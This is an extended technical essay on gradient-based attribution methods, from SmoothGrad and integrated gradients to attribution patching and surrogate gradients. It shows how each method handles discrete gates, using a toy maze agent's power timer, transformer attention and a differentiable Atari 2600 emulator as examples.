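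These experiments all use image classifiers, whose inputs change gradually, and they support smoothing for the problem it was meant to solve. None of them tests whether a smoothed gradient finds a counter, a flag or a mode switch. The evidence on discrete logic comes from the robotics work on jumps and from the earlier comparison of two time-series functions, in which SmoothGrad assigned importance to a variable that had no influence. Averaging gradients did not fix the error in either case.

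### Choosing the noise width and reporting it

A single percentage of the range is a poor default for state variables. For a timer that runs from 0 to 60, the usual 10% to 20% gives a σ of 6 to 12 frames. Even with σ = 12, only about one noisy copy in 3.5 million crosses the gate when t = 60. Each variable needs its own σ, in its own units, and the right size depends on the purpose.

To remove ripples, σ should be comparable to the distance over which the gradient fluctuates and much smaller than the distance to the nearest gate. For the rippled maze agent, that means noise of about 0.05 on the distance and none on the timer. The averaged gradient then describes the agent's behaviour while power lasts, which is what most people want from a local explanation. Recomputing the score with σ halved and doubled shows whether the choice matters. If the score stabilises over that range, the noise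 has probably averaged out the ripples. If it keeps shrinking as σ grows, the average may be mixing states from both sides of a gate.

To look for a gate, σ has to be about as large as the margin, and the gradient has to be estimated from the outputs. Since the margin is usually unknown, one can double σ repeatedly until the gradient of the smoothed function peaks. For a single step, the peak occurs when σ equals the margin, and the jump is the peak gradient times σ times 4.13 (0.00484 × 60 × 4.13 = 1.2). Sweeping the timer from 60 to 0 gives the margin and the jump exactly, without negative timers, so the noisy method is worth using only when there are too many variables to sweep, because one set of noisy runs gives estimates for all of them. Suh and colleagues show that the variance of such estimates can grow with the number of noisy quantities and as σ shrinks, but not with the steepness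 of the function.

To interpret a smoothed attribution, readers need to know which variables received noise, how much, and what happened to copies outside the legal range. They also need to know the number of copies, the standard error, how signs were treated, and whether the score is an average of gradients or the gradient of an average. For the maze agent at d = 4 and t = 60, a report could specify Gaussian noise with σ = 60 frames on the timer only, 50 copies and signed averages. The average gradient would be about −0.07 for distance and exactly 0 for the timer, while the output-based gradient for the timer would be about 0.005, with a standard error of 0.001. About 16% of copies would have crossed the gate, all at negative timer values. The difference between the two timer gradients is the most useful part of that report, since it indicates either a jump or a slope too steep to show up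 in the sampled gradients.

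## Integrating gradients along a path

Noisy copies of the input reach the timer's gate only if the noise happens to be wide enough. A path can cross the gate deliberately, because whoever computes the attribution can choose a starting state on the other side. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed a method of this type, integrated gradients, in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. It moves in a straight line from a reference input, the baseline, to the actual input and accumulates gradients on the way. The score for variable i is

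IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here x is the input, x′ is the baseline, and α runs from 0 to 1 along the line between them. The integral is the average slope of the output with respect to variable i along this line, so the score is that average times the change in the variable.

The scores for all the variables add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. This follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. Each small movement along the path changes the output by the sum, over all the variables, of the slope times the change in that variable, and these output changes add up to the total. The proof requires f to be continuous and to have slopes almost everywhere. Networks built from ReLUs and S-curves meet these conditions, but a program with an exact step isn't continuous.

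### Choosing the baseline

Suppose the maze agent computes its gate with the logistic curve from before, with k = 50 and the switch at t = 0.5. At d = 4 and t = 60, the score for approaching the ghost is 0.6, and the local gradient with respect to the timer is practically zero. Integrated gradients can assign the timer almost any attribution from 0 to 1.99, depending on the baseline.

| Baseline | Output at baseline | Score for distance | Score for timer | Sum |
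|---|---|---|---|---|
| d = 10, t = 0 | 0 | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.6 |
| d = 4, t = 0 | −0.6 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| d = 10, t = 60 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| d = 0, t = 0 | −1 | −0.39 | 1.99 | 1.6 |

On the path from the baseline d = 10, t = 0, both variables change together. The timer passes its gate less than 1% of the way along, when the ghost is still 9.95 steps away. At that distance, chasing and fleeing have almost the same score, so crossing the gate adds only 0.01. Nearly all of the remaining change comes from the ghost's approach while power is on. This baseline is suited to comparing the agent's score with its score when there is no ghost nearby and no power.

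With the baseline d = 4, t = 0, only the timer changes, so completeness means the timer gets the whole 1.2. This measures how much the agent's power matters with the ghost where it is, which is probably what most people mean when they ask whether the timer drives the decision. But the integral then equals f(4, 60) − f(4, 0), which can be computed from two runs of the model. Integrated gradients save work only when several variables differ from the baseline and the change has to be divided among them.

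The usual advice on baselines favours the first row. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with an output near zero that also conveys "a complete absence of signal", such as a black image. A distant ghost and no power seem to fit that description, yet this baseline nearly hides the timer's effect. Another common default is to set every input to zero. In the maze, this puts the ghost on top of a player with no power, which is the most dangerous state in the game, so it doesn't convey an absence of signal.

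The timer's score also depends on where the gate lies along the path. With the baseline d = 10, t = 0, the timer would get 0.24 and distance 0.36 if the agent stopped chasing at t = 12 instead of t = 0.5. A threshold of 30 would give the timer 0.6 and distance 0, and a threshold of 50 would give the timer 1.0 and distance −0.4. In every case, turning the power off at d = 4 lowers the output by 1.2. With the original threshold, reducing the frames left from 60 to one doesn't change the agent's output, but it raises the timer's score from 0.01 to 0.6.

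The same difficulty arises with images. Choi, Duplessis and Belongie (2025), in *Unlearning-based Neural Interpretations*, call the baseline problem "largely unsolved". They show that a black baseline makes it hard to attribute a model's output to dark parts of an object, because the method multiplies by the difference between pixel and baseline, which is small for a dark pixel. For the same reason, a timer that equals its baseline value gets an attribution of exactly zero.

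They instead compute a baseline from the model. They adjust the network's weights slightly so that it unlearns the prediction, then search for a small change to the image that makes the original network respond as the adjusted one does. If the baseline lacks the relevant features, the network's confidence should rise steadily along the path to the image. On a ResNet-18, the rank correlation between confidence and progress along the path was 0.97 with their baselines and 0.69 with standard integrated gradients. However, the method is a poor fit for gates because the search has a fixed limit on how far the baseline may lie from the input. A baseline within 10 frames of t = 60 would never cross the timer's threshold.

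### The same total, divided differently

A straight line is only one path from the baseline to the input. Another starts at d = 10, t = 0, turns the power on, and then brings the ghost closer. Along this path, the timer gets an attribution of 0 and distance gets 0.6, because power makes no difference when the ghost is at distance 10. In the opposite order, the ghost's approach lowers the output by 0.6 and the power then raises it by 1.2, so distance gets −0.6 and the timer gets 1.2. Averaging the attributions from the two orders, which is the Shapley–Shubik method from economics, gives 0 for distance and 0.6 for the timer.

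All of these answers satisfy completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues defend the straight line because it is the only single path that always gives equal scores to two variables with interchangeable roles and equal values. They concede that choosing between a straight line and an average over orders is somewhat subjective. In their example, the output is the smaller of two variables, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3). Integrated gradients give all the credit to the first variable, while averaging over orders splits it equally.

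Symmetry gives little reason to prefer one path in the maze, because distance and time are not interchangeable there. Anyone who wants to know the effect of switching off the power should choose a path or baseline that measures it. A general impossibility theorem for complete methods also limits what readers can infer from their scores about changes near the input.

### Stepping over the gate

Software approximates the integral by summing gradients at m evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum within 5% of the integral, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a highly nonlinear translation network. A steep gate can need even more steps. With baseline d = 4, t = 0, the correct score for the timer is 1.2, but the sum gives the following:

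| Number of steps | Timer score |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.00 |
| 240 | 3.75 |
| 300 | 0.16 |
| 1,000 | 1.18 |

With 50 steps, the first point after the baseline is at t = 1.2, where the gate has already switched and the slope is almost zero. With 240 steps, one point lands on the steepest part of the gate, and the sum is computed as if that slope lasted a quarter of a frame. With 300 steps, the two nearest points fall on either side of the steep part. The error bound that Choi and colleagues derive accounts for this because it grows with the curvature along the path.

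Evaluating each gradient at the middle of its step takes no extra computation. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026), a paper on how steering changes language models' refusals, notes that this makes the error shrink with the square of the number of steps, rather than in proportion to the number of steps, as it does with the usual endpoints. But that rate applies only once the steps are small compared with the gate. With 50 midpoints, the timer's score is 0.48, and the error is smaller only because a point happened to fall at t = 0.6.

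Sundararajan and colleagues recommend comparing the sum of the scores with the actual change in output and adding steps if they disagree. This comparison reveals every error in the table above. It also reveals the error for an exact step function, where the timer's score stays at 0 however many steps are used, so the gap never closes. If a function is smooth apart from jumps, the gap left after adding many steps is the total of the jumps along the path. Recording the output at each point where the gradient is computed shows where the jumps are. In the 50-step sum, the output goes from −0.6 at the baseline to 0.6 at the next point, which reveals the gate that the gradients did not detect.

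A small gap is weaker evidence. From baseline d = 10, t = 0, the 50-step sum also steps over the gate, but it gives distance 0.6 and the timer 0, and the total is exactly right because two errors of 0.01 cancel. These errors are tiny, but the check would also miss the much larger differences between paths. It shows that the scores add up to the change in output, which they can do even when they are divided wrongly among the inputs. Tests on Boolean formulas and molecules, where the responsible inputs are known, are therefore needed as a separate check.

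### States between the endpoints

All of the timer's credit comes from values close to t = 0.5, although the game has no half frames. This is harmless when only the timer changes, because the total depends on the two endpoints, both of which are ordinary game states. When several variables change, how credit is divided among them can depend on what the network does in states that never occur.

Suppose an agent attacks only if two bits, p and q, are both 1. The functions ReLU(p + q − 1) and ReLU(2p + q − 2) agree on all four combinations of bits. From a baseline of (0, 0) to an input of (1, 1), integrated gradients give p and q half each for the first function, but two thirds and one third for the second. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that two networks with equal outputs on every input get equal scores. That result doesn't apply here because the functions differ at some fractional values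 of p and q along the path. Those values never occur in ordinary play, so play cannot distinguish the two functions.

The same problem is easier to see with screenshots. If the ghost is in different places in two screenshots, the midpoint of the straight line between them is an image with two faint ghosts. The gradient there describes how the network responds to an image it has never received as input.

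Sundararajan and colleagues similarly object that averaging over orders tests combinations of baseline and input values that may look nothing like the training data. This seems right for images. For whole-number state variables, though, averaging over orders often tests more realistic inputs than integrating gradients along a straight path does. Changing one variable at a time visits d = 4, t = 0 and d = 10, t = 60, and the game produces both. It also visits some impossible states if the variables constrain each other. The number of orders grows as the factorial of the number of variables, but with two or three variables every order is easy to run.

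### Averaging over baselines

If no baseline is obviously right, one can average the scores over many baselines drawn from recorded play. Sarpong and Commey list this kind of sampling from the training data as a common choice. *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) shows that the averaged scores then add up to the output minus the average output at the baselines.

Suppose the maze agent has power in half of the recorded states, and all distances from 0 to 10 are equally common in each half. The average output is 0, so the change to divide is again 0.6. The timer gets about 0.50 and distance about 0.10, nearly the reverse of the division when starting from d = 10, t = 0.

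The timer's score varies widely around its average, from 0 for every baseline with power to between 0.01 and 1.99 for those without. Publishing the individual scores, or at least separate averages for the two halves, would show this. The average also depends on who played. A skilled player who has power in 90% of frames would lower it to about 0.10 without any change in the agent.

### Attention as a switch

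Large language models contain many steep gates that nobody explicitly programmed. These models are transformers, which process text as a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words) and use attention heads to move information between positions. At each position, a head computes a query and compares it with a key at every position it can read from. Softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and the head outputs the weighted average of the values at those positions. If one score is far above the others, its weight is nearly 1 and the head in effect selects a single position.

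With two positions, the attention weight of the first is the logistic function of its lead in score over the second. At a lead of 10 the head is saturated, like the power timer's gate at 60 frames. The weight is 0.99995 and its derivative is only 0.000045. If a different key changed the lead to −10, a linear estimate from the gradient would have the weight falling by 0.0009, but it would actually fall by 0.9999.

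This matters for activation patching, a common way to locate the parts of a model that produce a behaviour. The method runs the model on two related prompts, replaces one component's activation in the first run with its value from the second, and measures the change in output. Because it intervenes on the model, it measures the effect directly, but each component needs its own run. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion neuron activations for a single 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla 70B, a large language model.

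Neel Nanda's attribution patching replaces those runs with a first-order estimate:

estimated effect = (a′ − a) · ∇ₐM

Here a is the component's current activation, a′ is its value on the other prompt, and M is the output of interest. The estimate takes two forward passes and one backward pass, which gives the gradients for every component. It fails when replacing a with a′ flips a saturated switch.

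### AtP* and integrated gradients on circuits

Kramár and colleagues were mainly worried about false negatives, which are components that matter but get a low estimate. People usually run the actual patch on the top-ranked components afterwards, which exposes false positives, but they don't check components near the bottom of the list. Kramár and colleagues traced many false negatives in Pythia-12B to queries and keys feeding saturated attention.

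Their method AtP\* fixes this by recomputing the softmax with the replacement query or key, then multiplying the actual change in the attention weights by the gradient with respect to those weights. In the two-position example, it would use the correct value of −0.9999 and approximate only the downstream effect. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

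AtP\* also addresses cancellation. Suppose a component raises the output by 1.00 directly and lowers it by 0.95 through later layers, for a total effect of 0.05. If the gradient overestimates the second effect by 5%, the estimated total is 0.0025, a twentieth of the true value. AtP\* therefore repeats the backward pass once per layer, blocking the gradient through a different layer each time, and averages the absolute values of the estimates.

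On Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, ordinary attribution patching found the most important components with less total compute than the other approximations tested, and AtP\* improved on it. On a prompt about cities and countries, most of the gain for attention came from the softmax repair. The tests scored only the ranking of components, so they don't show how accurate the estimated effect sizes are. Kramár and colleagues also showed how to bound what AtP\* misses by patching random subsets of the remaining components and comparing the outputs for subsets that include each component with those for subsets that don't.

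Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, instead used a path to address saturation. They scored edges, the connections between components, to find a circuit, a small set of edges that reproduces the model's behaviour on a task. Edge attribution patching (EAP) uses only the gradient on the original prompt. Their version, EAP-IG, averages gradients over five blends of the two prompts' embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens inside the model. If the lead moved from −10 to 10 along the path, five gradients would recover 86% of the change in the attention weight. If it moved from −50 to 50, they would recover about 0.2%, because none of the five points would be close enough to the switch.

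Hanna and colleagues tested six tasks on GPT-2 small, which has 32,491 edges. They replaced the activations on every edge outside the circuit with those from the other prompt and measured the fraction of the model's performance that remained. EAP-IG matched or beat EAP throughout. Its lead was about 0.1 for completing a range of years and at least 0.2 for matching capitals to countries. On subject–verb agreement, EAP's circuits failed completely until they had 1,000 edges. But on indirect object identification (IOI), where the model must complete "John gave a bottle of milk to" with the other person's name, both methods levelled off near 0.6, while true activation patching passed 0.8.

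EAP-IG did not consistently estimate individual effects more accurately than EAP, and its ranking of all the edges agreed less with activation patching. Its advantage was in the few dozen most important edges. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit that includes EAP-IG among its stable methods, describes the EAP-IG score as complete, but completeness, which holds for inputs, is not guaranteed for internal activations. If an activation is the square of the input and the output is the square of the activation, moving the input from 0 to 1 changes the output by 1. The EAP-IG score is only two thirds because the activation does not change at a constant rate along the path.

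### Repairs from 2025 and 2026

Later methods change the path, the backward pass or the order of the approximation. In *EAP-GP*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) made the path follow the difference between the gradients on the two prompts to avoid flat regions. They reported circuits up to 17.7% more faithful than those of existing methods.

*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) identifies another way attention gradients can vanish. If two positions hold the same information and one loses attention, softmax shifts that attention to the other and the head's output stays the same. Each position then gets a gradient near zero, like each of two power-ups that are both on. The paper's method, GIM, modifies the softmax gradient to give such positions credit. This suits interventions that change both positions but not those that change only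 one.

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) replaces ordinary gradients with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, a set of rules for passing credit backwards through a network. For the outputs of GPT-2 Large's feed-forward layers on IOI, this raised the correlation with activation patching from 0.006 to 0.956 with the same number of passes. However, one of the rules treats attention weights as constants, so queries and keys, which act only through those weights, would get no credit. Holding the maze agent's gate constant would likewise improve the score for distance but leave the timer's score at zero. The reported tests cover feed-forward outputs, attention outputs and the running total that the layers add to, so they do not measure the credit that queries and keys lose.

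*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) is the most extensive recent comparison. Zhang and Wang add the second-order term of the Taylor expansion, ½δᵀHδ, where δ is the change in activation and H is the matrix of second derivatives. Computing this term takes one extra backward pass and doesn't require building H. A five-step version splits δ into five parts and corrects each one. It uses ten backward passes per component, the same as ten-step integrated gradients. The percentages below are average errors on the five most important components, relative to the range of true effects.

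| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Integrated gradients, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | not run |

Zhang and Wang estimate that integrated gradients would need about 25 GPU-days per task on Llama-3.1-8B. The one-step correction made the estimates worse on Pythia-410M, where the change in activation was too large for it. The errors on factual recall are odd, because an exact integral along the path of a single patch equals that patch's effect. The estimates from the two most accurate methods agree almost perfectly but are still off by 40%. Perhaps they have converged on something slightly different from the measured effect, in which case more steps would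 not help.

GIM did worse than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks in this comparison, although its designers built it to find circuits, not to estimate the effects of single components. The comparison did not include AtP\*. Zhang and Wang argue that most of the error comes from how the network responds downstream, whereas Kramár and colleagues traced much of it to the softmax immediately after the patched component. Both can be right, because Zhang and Wang studied the outputs of heads and neurons, while the saturated cases that Kramár and colleagues found were in queries and keys.

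For a saturated switch, the second-order term is more useful as a warning than as a correction. In the two-position example, it raises the estimated fall from 0.0009 to 0.01, while the true fall is 0.9999. But the correction is ten times the original estimate, and Zhang and Wang use this ratio as a reliability score. They recommend recomputing any component whose ratio is above about 0.3. On Pythia-410M, that threshold caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but it flagged 40% of all components. An exact step also has no second derivative to detect. Their rule flags every estimate of exactly zero, so it would flag the power timer along with every variable the agent truly ignores.

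*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) measures the effects of a small number of well-chosen components by patching them, then uses the errors in their estimates to adjust the estimates for the rest. This works because a few components account for most of the error and each component's error is similar across prompts of the same task. The correction helps an unmeasured component only if its error follows a pattern that the measured ones share, so a switch that behaves unlike the others has to be patched directly.

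## Replacing a discrete step with a differentiable stand-in

Sampling more points along a path and adding second-order corrections both fail on an exact step, because its derivatives are zero on either side. Engineers who train systems containing such steps often leave the step in place but substitute the derivative of a smooth function when the software computes derivatives. This substitute, called a surrogate gradient, gives the power timer a nonzero score, but the size of that score depends on which smooth function they chose.

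### One value forwards, another derivative backwards

The usual construction is the straight-through estimator. Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013), in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation*, introduced the name and credited the idea to Geoffrey Hinton. They wanted to train networks in which some units switch large parts of the computation on or off, so their problem was also one of gates. If "hard" is the exact value of a step and "soft" is the value of its smooth stand-in, the program computes

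soft + stopgrad(hard − soft)

The stopgrad operation returns its argument unchanged but makes the software treat it as a constant when computing derivatives. The soft terms cancel in the forward pass, leaving the exact value, and only the derivative of the soft term remains in the backward pass.

For the maze agent, the S-curve σ(kt) = 1/(1 + e^(−kt)) can stand in for 1[t > 0]. With k = 0.05 and t = 60, the soft value is 0.953, but the gate still uses the hard value of 1, so the agent's score is still 0.6. The S-curve's slope there is kσ(1 − σ), or 0.00226 per frame. At d = 4 the score changes by 1.2 for each unit of the gate, so the timer's gradient is 1.2 × 0.00226, about 0.0027. The gradient for distance is still −0.1.

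*Switchable Activation Networks* (2026) uses the same σ(1 − σ) rule to train on/off gates inside a network. *A Principled Bayesian Framework for Training Binary and Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) notes that some papers use "straight-through" for a cruder method, which sets the step's derivative to 1, while others use it for an estimator derived from a probabilistic model of the unit. For the timer, the two versions differ by a factor of more than 400.

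| Stand-in for the step | Timer gradient at t = 60 | Timer gradient at t = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid, k = 0.01 | 0.0027 | 0.0030 |
| Sigmoid, k = 0.05 | 0.0027 | 0.015 |
| Sigmoid, k = 0.5 | 0.00000000000006 | 0.14 |
| Fast sigmoid, steepness 0.5 | 0.0003 | 0.13 |
| Derivative set to 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The fast sigmoid has heavier tails than the ordinary sigmoid. Its slope is proportional to 1/(β|t| + 1)², where β is the steepness. In the table, it is scaled to rise by 1 in total, like the ordinary sigmoid. With steepness 0.5, the two curves give nearly the same score at t = 1, but their scores differ by a factor of several billion at t = 60.

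These differences would change what someone reports about the agent. With one frame of power left, the timer ranks above distance (0.14 against 0.1) if k = 0.5, but far below it if k = 0.05. At t = 60, a sigmoid centred on zero can give the timer at most 0.0045, which it does at k = 0.026. Multiplying that maximum by the margin of 60 frames gives 0.27, less than a quarter of the jump.

Surrogate gradients can distinguish the two agents at t = 60, which exact derivatives could not do. The agent that always chases has no gate in its score, so every stand-in gives its timer a gradient of 0, while a sigmoid with k = 0.05 gives the other agent's timer a nonzero gradient. But using a surrogate requires finding the step in the program, and a trained network that switches through a combination of ReLUs has no single line of code to replace.

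The score also depends on how the programmer wrote the condition. Suppose the program converts frames to seconds and tests whether t/60 is above zero. The agent still behaves as before in every state, but with k = 0.05 the timer's gradient per frame falls from 0.0027 to 0.00025. Integrated gradients avoid this problem when two networks give the same output for every input.

### What the substituted slope measures

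In one simple case, a surrogate gradient is the true gradient of a function smoothed by adding noise to the agent's threshold instead of to the timer. If that noise follows a logistic distribution, the gate is on with probability σ(kt). At k = 0.05, the threshold has a standard deviation of about 36 frames, and the derivative of the average score at t = 60 is 0.0027. At k = 0.5, the standard deviation is about 3.6 frames, so the gradient vanishes at t = 60.

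Gygax and Zenke (2024), in *Elucidating the theoretical underpinnings of surrogate gradient learning in spiking neural networks*, analyse surrogate derivatives for artificial neurons that either emit a pulse (a spike) or stay silent. For a single neuron that fires randomly, the surrogate derivative equals the derivative of the average output if its shape matches the noise. Choosing a surrogate derivative for a deterministic agent therefore amounts to choosing noise that the agent doesn't have.

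The equality does not extend to several layers of neurons. Gygax and Zenke built a small network of steep sigmoids, which has a true gradient, and compared that gradient with surrogate gradients computed using a flatter sigmoid. One weight affected the output through a positive path and a negative path. In the steep-sigmoid network, the negative path was closer to saturation, so the positive path dominated. The flatter sigmoid gave the negative path enough slope to dominate instead, so the surrogate gradient had the wrong sign. Bengio and colleagues had warned that the simplest version of their estimator is biased and is guaranteed to have the correct sign only for a single layer.

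In a cautious version of the maze agent, this can change the sign of an attribution. Suppose the agent hurries when fewer frames remain, so that its score for approaching the ghost is 0.2 lower whenever t is above 40. As power drains from 60 frames, the score first rises by 0.2 and later falls by 1.2. With k = 0.5, the surrogate gradient for the timer is negative because only the gate at 40 is close enough to have a noticeable effect. With k = 0.05, it is positive, at 0.0007, because the larger gate at zero now contributes more than the gate at 40. The negative sign is correct if the timer loses 20 or 30 frames, and the positive sign is correct if it loses all 60.

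Surrogate gradients may not be the gradient of any function. *Surrogate Gradient Learning in Spiking Neural Networks* (2019) suggested thinking of them as the gradient of a "virtual surrogate loss", which can be plotted by integrating the surrogate gradient along a line. Such a curve exists along any one line, but Gygax and Zenke showed that generally no single function fits all lines. They integrated the surrogate gradient around a closed loop in a network's parameter space. A true gradient would integrate to 0 because the loop ends where it began, but the surrogate's integral stayed nonzero however finely they divided the loop.

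The maze agent's surrogate gradient fails the same test. With k = 0.05 and the ghost at distance 4, the timer runs from 60 down to 1. The ghost then moves to distance 10, the timer is reset to 60, and the ghost returns to distance 4. Power stays on throughout, and the score starts and ends at 0.6, but the surrogate gradients along the path add up to −0.53 instead of 0. Completeness fails for the same reason. Integrating the surrogate gradient from t = 0 to t = 60 at distance 4 attributes 0.54 to the timer, although the score changes by 1.2.

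The other part of the calculation, from the gate to the output, can also be wrong. *Categorical Reparameterization with Denoising Diffusion models* (2026) explains why. When a model chooses randomly among discrete options, the true gradient contains the differences in output between pairs of options. Straight-through replaces each difference with a slope multiplied by the distance between the options. In the maze this introduces no error, because the score is linear in the gate. But squaring the gate before using it would double the timer's gradient without changing any output.

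### Selecting one of many

A gate with more than two settings needs a different stand-in. Suppose the agent can chase, flee or collect pellets, and picks the behaviour with the highest internal score. The usual relaxation gives each option a softmax weight,

w_i = e^(ℓ_i/T) / Σ_j e^(ℓ_j/T)

where ℓ_i is the option's score and T is a positive number called the temperature. The program then averages the options' outputs using these weights. With scores of 4, 1 and 0, a temperature of 1 gives weights of about 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02. At a temperature of 10 they are 0.41, 0.31 and 0.28, so the average mixes three behaviours almost equally. At 0.1 the first weight is so close to 1 that its derivative practically disappears. With only two options, softmax reduces to a sigmoid whose slope parameter is 1/T, so the timer's k = 0.05 corresponds to a temperature of 20.

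The straight-through method can restore the exact choice here too. *Beyond ReinMax* (2026) gives the formula, in which the model runs with the selected option and only the backward pass differentiates the softmax. *Exact Discrete Stochastic Simulation with Deep-Learning-Scale Gradient Optimization* (2026) applies the idea to systems of random events. Its simulation moves through exact discrete states one event at a time, while the backward pass uses Gumbel-softmax, a relaxation that adds random noise to the scores before applying softmax. Higher temperatures give smoother gradients but a worse approximation to the discrete process. The gradients are biased but worked well for optimisation.

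Success in training is only indirect evidence that a stand-in is suitable for attribution. *Understanding Straight-Through Estimator in Training Activation Quantized Neural Nets* (2019) proves, for a simple network, that a well-chosen stand-in points on average in a direction that lowers the loss, while a poor one makes training unstable near some solutions. In *Training single-electron and single-photon stochastic physical neural networks* (2026), using a derivative of 1 in the hidden layer kept test accuracy below about 93%, whereas another estimator exceeded 98%. A researcher who trains with a bad stand-in can see the drop in accuracy, but one who uses it to explain a decision gets different scores with no similar sign that something is wrong.

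Errors can also build up over many successive steps. *Adaptive Surrogate Gradients for Sequential Reinforcement Learning in Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) compared surrogate and true gradients by their cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. With a shallow stand-in, the similarity fell towards 0 in deeper layers. A steeper stand-in would stay closer to the true gradient, but its gradient would vanish sooner. That trade-off matters for a game program, which makes one discrete decision after another.

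### An Atari 2600 with derivatives

In the most ambitious use of these methods on a game, Maier, Bayer and Krauss rebuilt the Atari 2600 console as two programs that can compute derivatives, one in the language Julia and one in JAX, a Python library (*A Differentiable Atari VCS*, preprint, June 2026). The console has a processor that runs instructions from a game cartridge, 128 bytes of memory and a chip that draws the picture line by line. Maier and colleagues checked both programs against an established emulator on 64 games. Memory matched exactly over 30 frames of each game, and every pixel matched over 60 frames.

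Video games are useful for attribution research because anyone can inspect how they work. A game cartridge contains the exact instructions that turn a joystick movement into a picture, whereas we usually don't know why a neural network produces a particular output. Other systems can be inspected too, but few are as complicated as a working computer.

The first change is to how the machine reads memory. Suppose the power timer is in byte 17 and holds 60. The differentiable machine represents the address as a one-hot list of 128 numbers, with a 1 in position 17 and 0 everywhere else. It multiplies this list by the memory contents, entry by entry, and adds up the products, which gives 60. The derivative of the result is 1 with respect to byte 17 and 0 with respect to every other byte. Reads from the cartridge work the same way, so gradients can link a pixel to particular bytes of the game.

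A conditional branch needs a real stand-in. The processor tests a flag, which is a single bit, and if the condition holds it adds an offset to the program counter, the address of the next instruction. Maier and colleagues write the condition as a number z, equal to 1 when the branch is taken and −1 when it is not, and relax the branch to

counter = next address + σ(αz) × offset

where α is the sharpness. A straight-through estimator then restores the exact counter in the forward pass.

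For a branch that skips 20 bytes, with α = 6, the derivative of the program counter with respect to the flag bit is about 0.6, but flipping the flag changes the counter by 20. No value of α makes the derivative larger than 9. After the branch, the machine fetches the next instruction with an exact one-hot read, which has no derivative with respect to the address. By these formulas, the surrogate gradient reaches the program counter but cannot pass through the fetch, so it doesn't reflect what the other instructions would have drawn.

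Instruction selection could use a softmax-weighted average of the results of all 256 possible operation codes. Maier and colleagues give the formula, but the machine they use for gradients selects the instruction with an ordinary switch, so its gradients don't measure the effect of running a different instruction.

Their main theorem states that the differentiable machine and the original produce identical states at every step, at any sharpness or temperature. This follows from the construction, because both machines select the same instruction, a one-hot read returns the stored byte, and the straight-through formula returns the exact branch. Rounding does not interfere, because 32-bit floating-point numbers represent whole numbers exactly up to about 16.8 million, far more than the console needs. If the machines agree after one step, they start the next in the same state, so they agree at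 every later step.

The exact forward pass is useful because the gradients apply to events in the real game rather than in an approximate copy that has drifted from it. But the proof of exactness doesn't depend on the shape of the soft function. A sigmoid that sloped the wrong way would leave the forward pass exact but reverse the sign of every branch gradient. Maier and colleagues call the gradients surrogate estimators, not derivatives of the original machine.

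### Content and index

Many discrete steps in the console choose one value from several. For example, the video chip decides which object is in front at each pixel and uses that object's colour. Maier and colleagues compare this to max-pooling, an operation in image networks that passes on the largest of a group of numbers. The program records which number was largest, and the backward pass sends the gradient to that number.

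When a discrete step selects one of several inputs, the selected value is the content and its position is the index. If a player's sprite is in front at some pixel, a small increase in its stored colour value raises the pixel's value by the same amount, so the gradient for the content is exact as long as the sprite stays in front. The recorded choice gives no gradient for the index, because it contains no information about what another choice would have produced.

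In the maze agent, the timer is an index that selects a formula, and the ghost's distance is content whose gradient passes through that formula. Recording which formula was selected explains why the gradient for distance was already correct, but it gives no information about the timer.

The same variable can be content in one computation and an index in another. If the game also drew a bar whose brightness followed the timer, the timer would be content for the bar and an index for the ghost's behaviour. The timer's gradient would be nonzero because of the bar's brightness, and someone could mistake that for evidence about the gate.

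### The joystick and the cannon

Maier and colleagues tested the machine on the original Space Invaders cartridge, in a scene 35 seconds after start-up. The joystick moves the player's cannon horizontally, but the cannon's position is an index that determines which columns of the screen the chip fills. The plain gradient from joystick to screen was therefore exactly zero everywhere, and a saliency map built on it would wrongly show that the joystick has no effect.

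They fixed this with a sampler that can draw the cannon between two columns. At position 50.3, for example, such a sampler blends 70% of the cannon drawn at column 50 with 30% of the cannon drawn at column 51. With this sampler, all the gradient for pushing right fell on the cannon, at the edges that change when it moves. They also tested which joystick direction would move the cannon right. The gradient was +35.7 for right, −35.7 for left and 0 for up and down, which matches the game's controls.

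This stand-in is better justified than the sigmoid on the timer. Blending two neighbouring pictures linearly gives a slope equal to the actual change in the picture when the cannon moves by one column. The gradient is therefore accurate for the small movements a player makes from frame to frame. It would be wrong for a move of ten columns, because it would multiply the change at the cannon's old edges by ten and leave its new location dark.

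The perfect score is less impressive than it sounds because the sampler controlled only the cannon's position, so its gradient could hardly have landed on the invaders. Maier and colleagues put the sampler there because they already knew that the position was the obstacle. Someone explaining an unfamiliar program would first have to find the obstacle, and the zero gradient would not show where it was. The preprint also gives no formula for the earlier step from joystick to position, which a game program would normally compute by testing the joystick's bits and branching.

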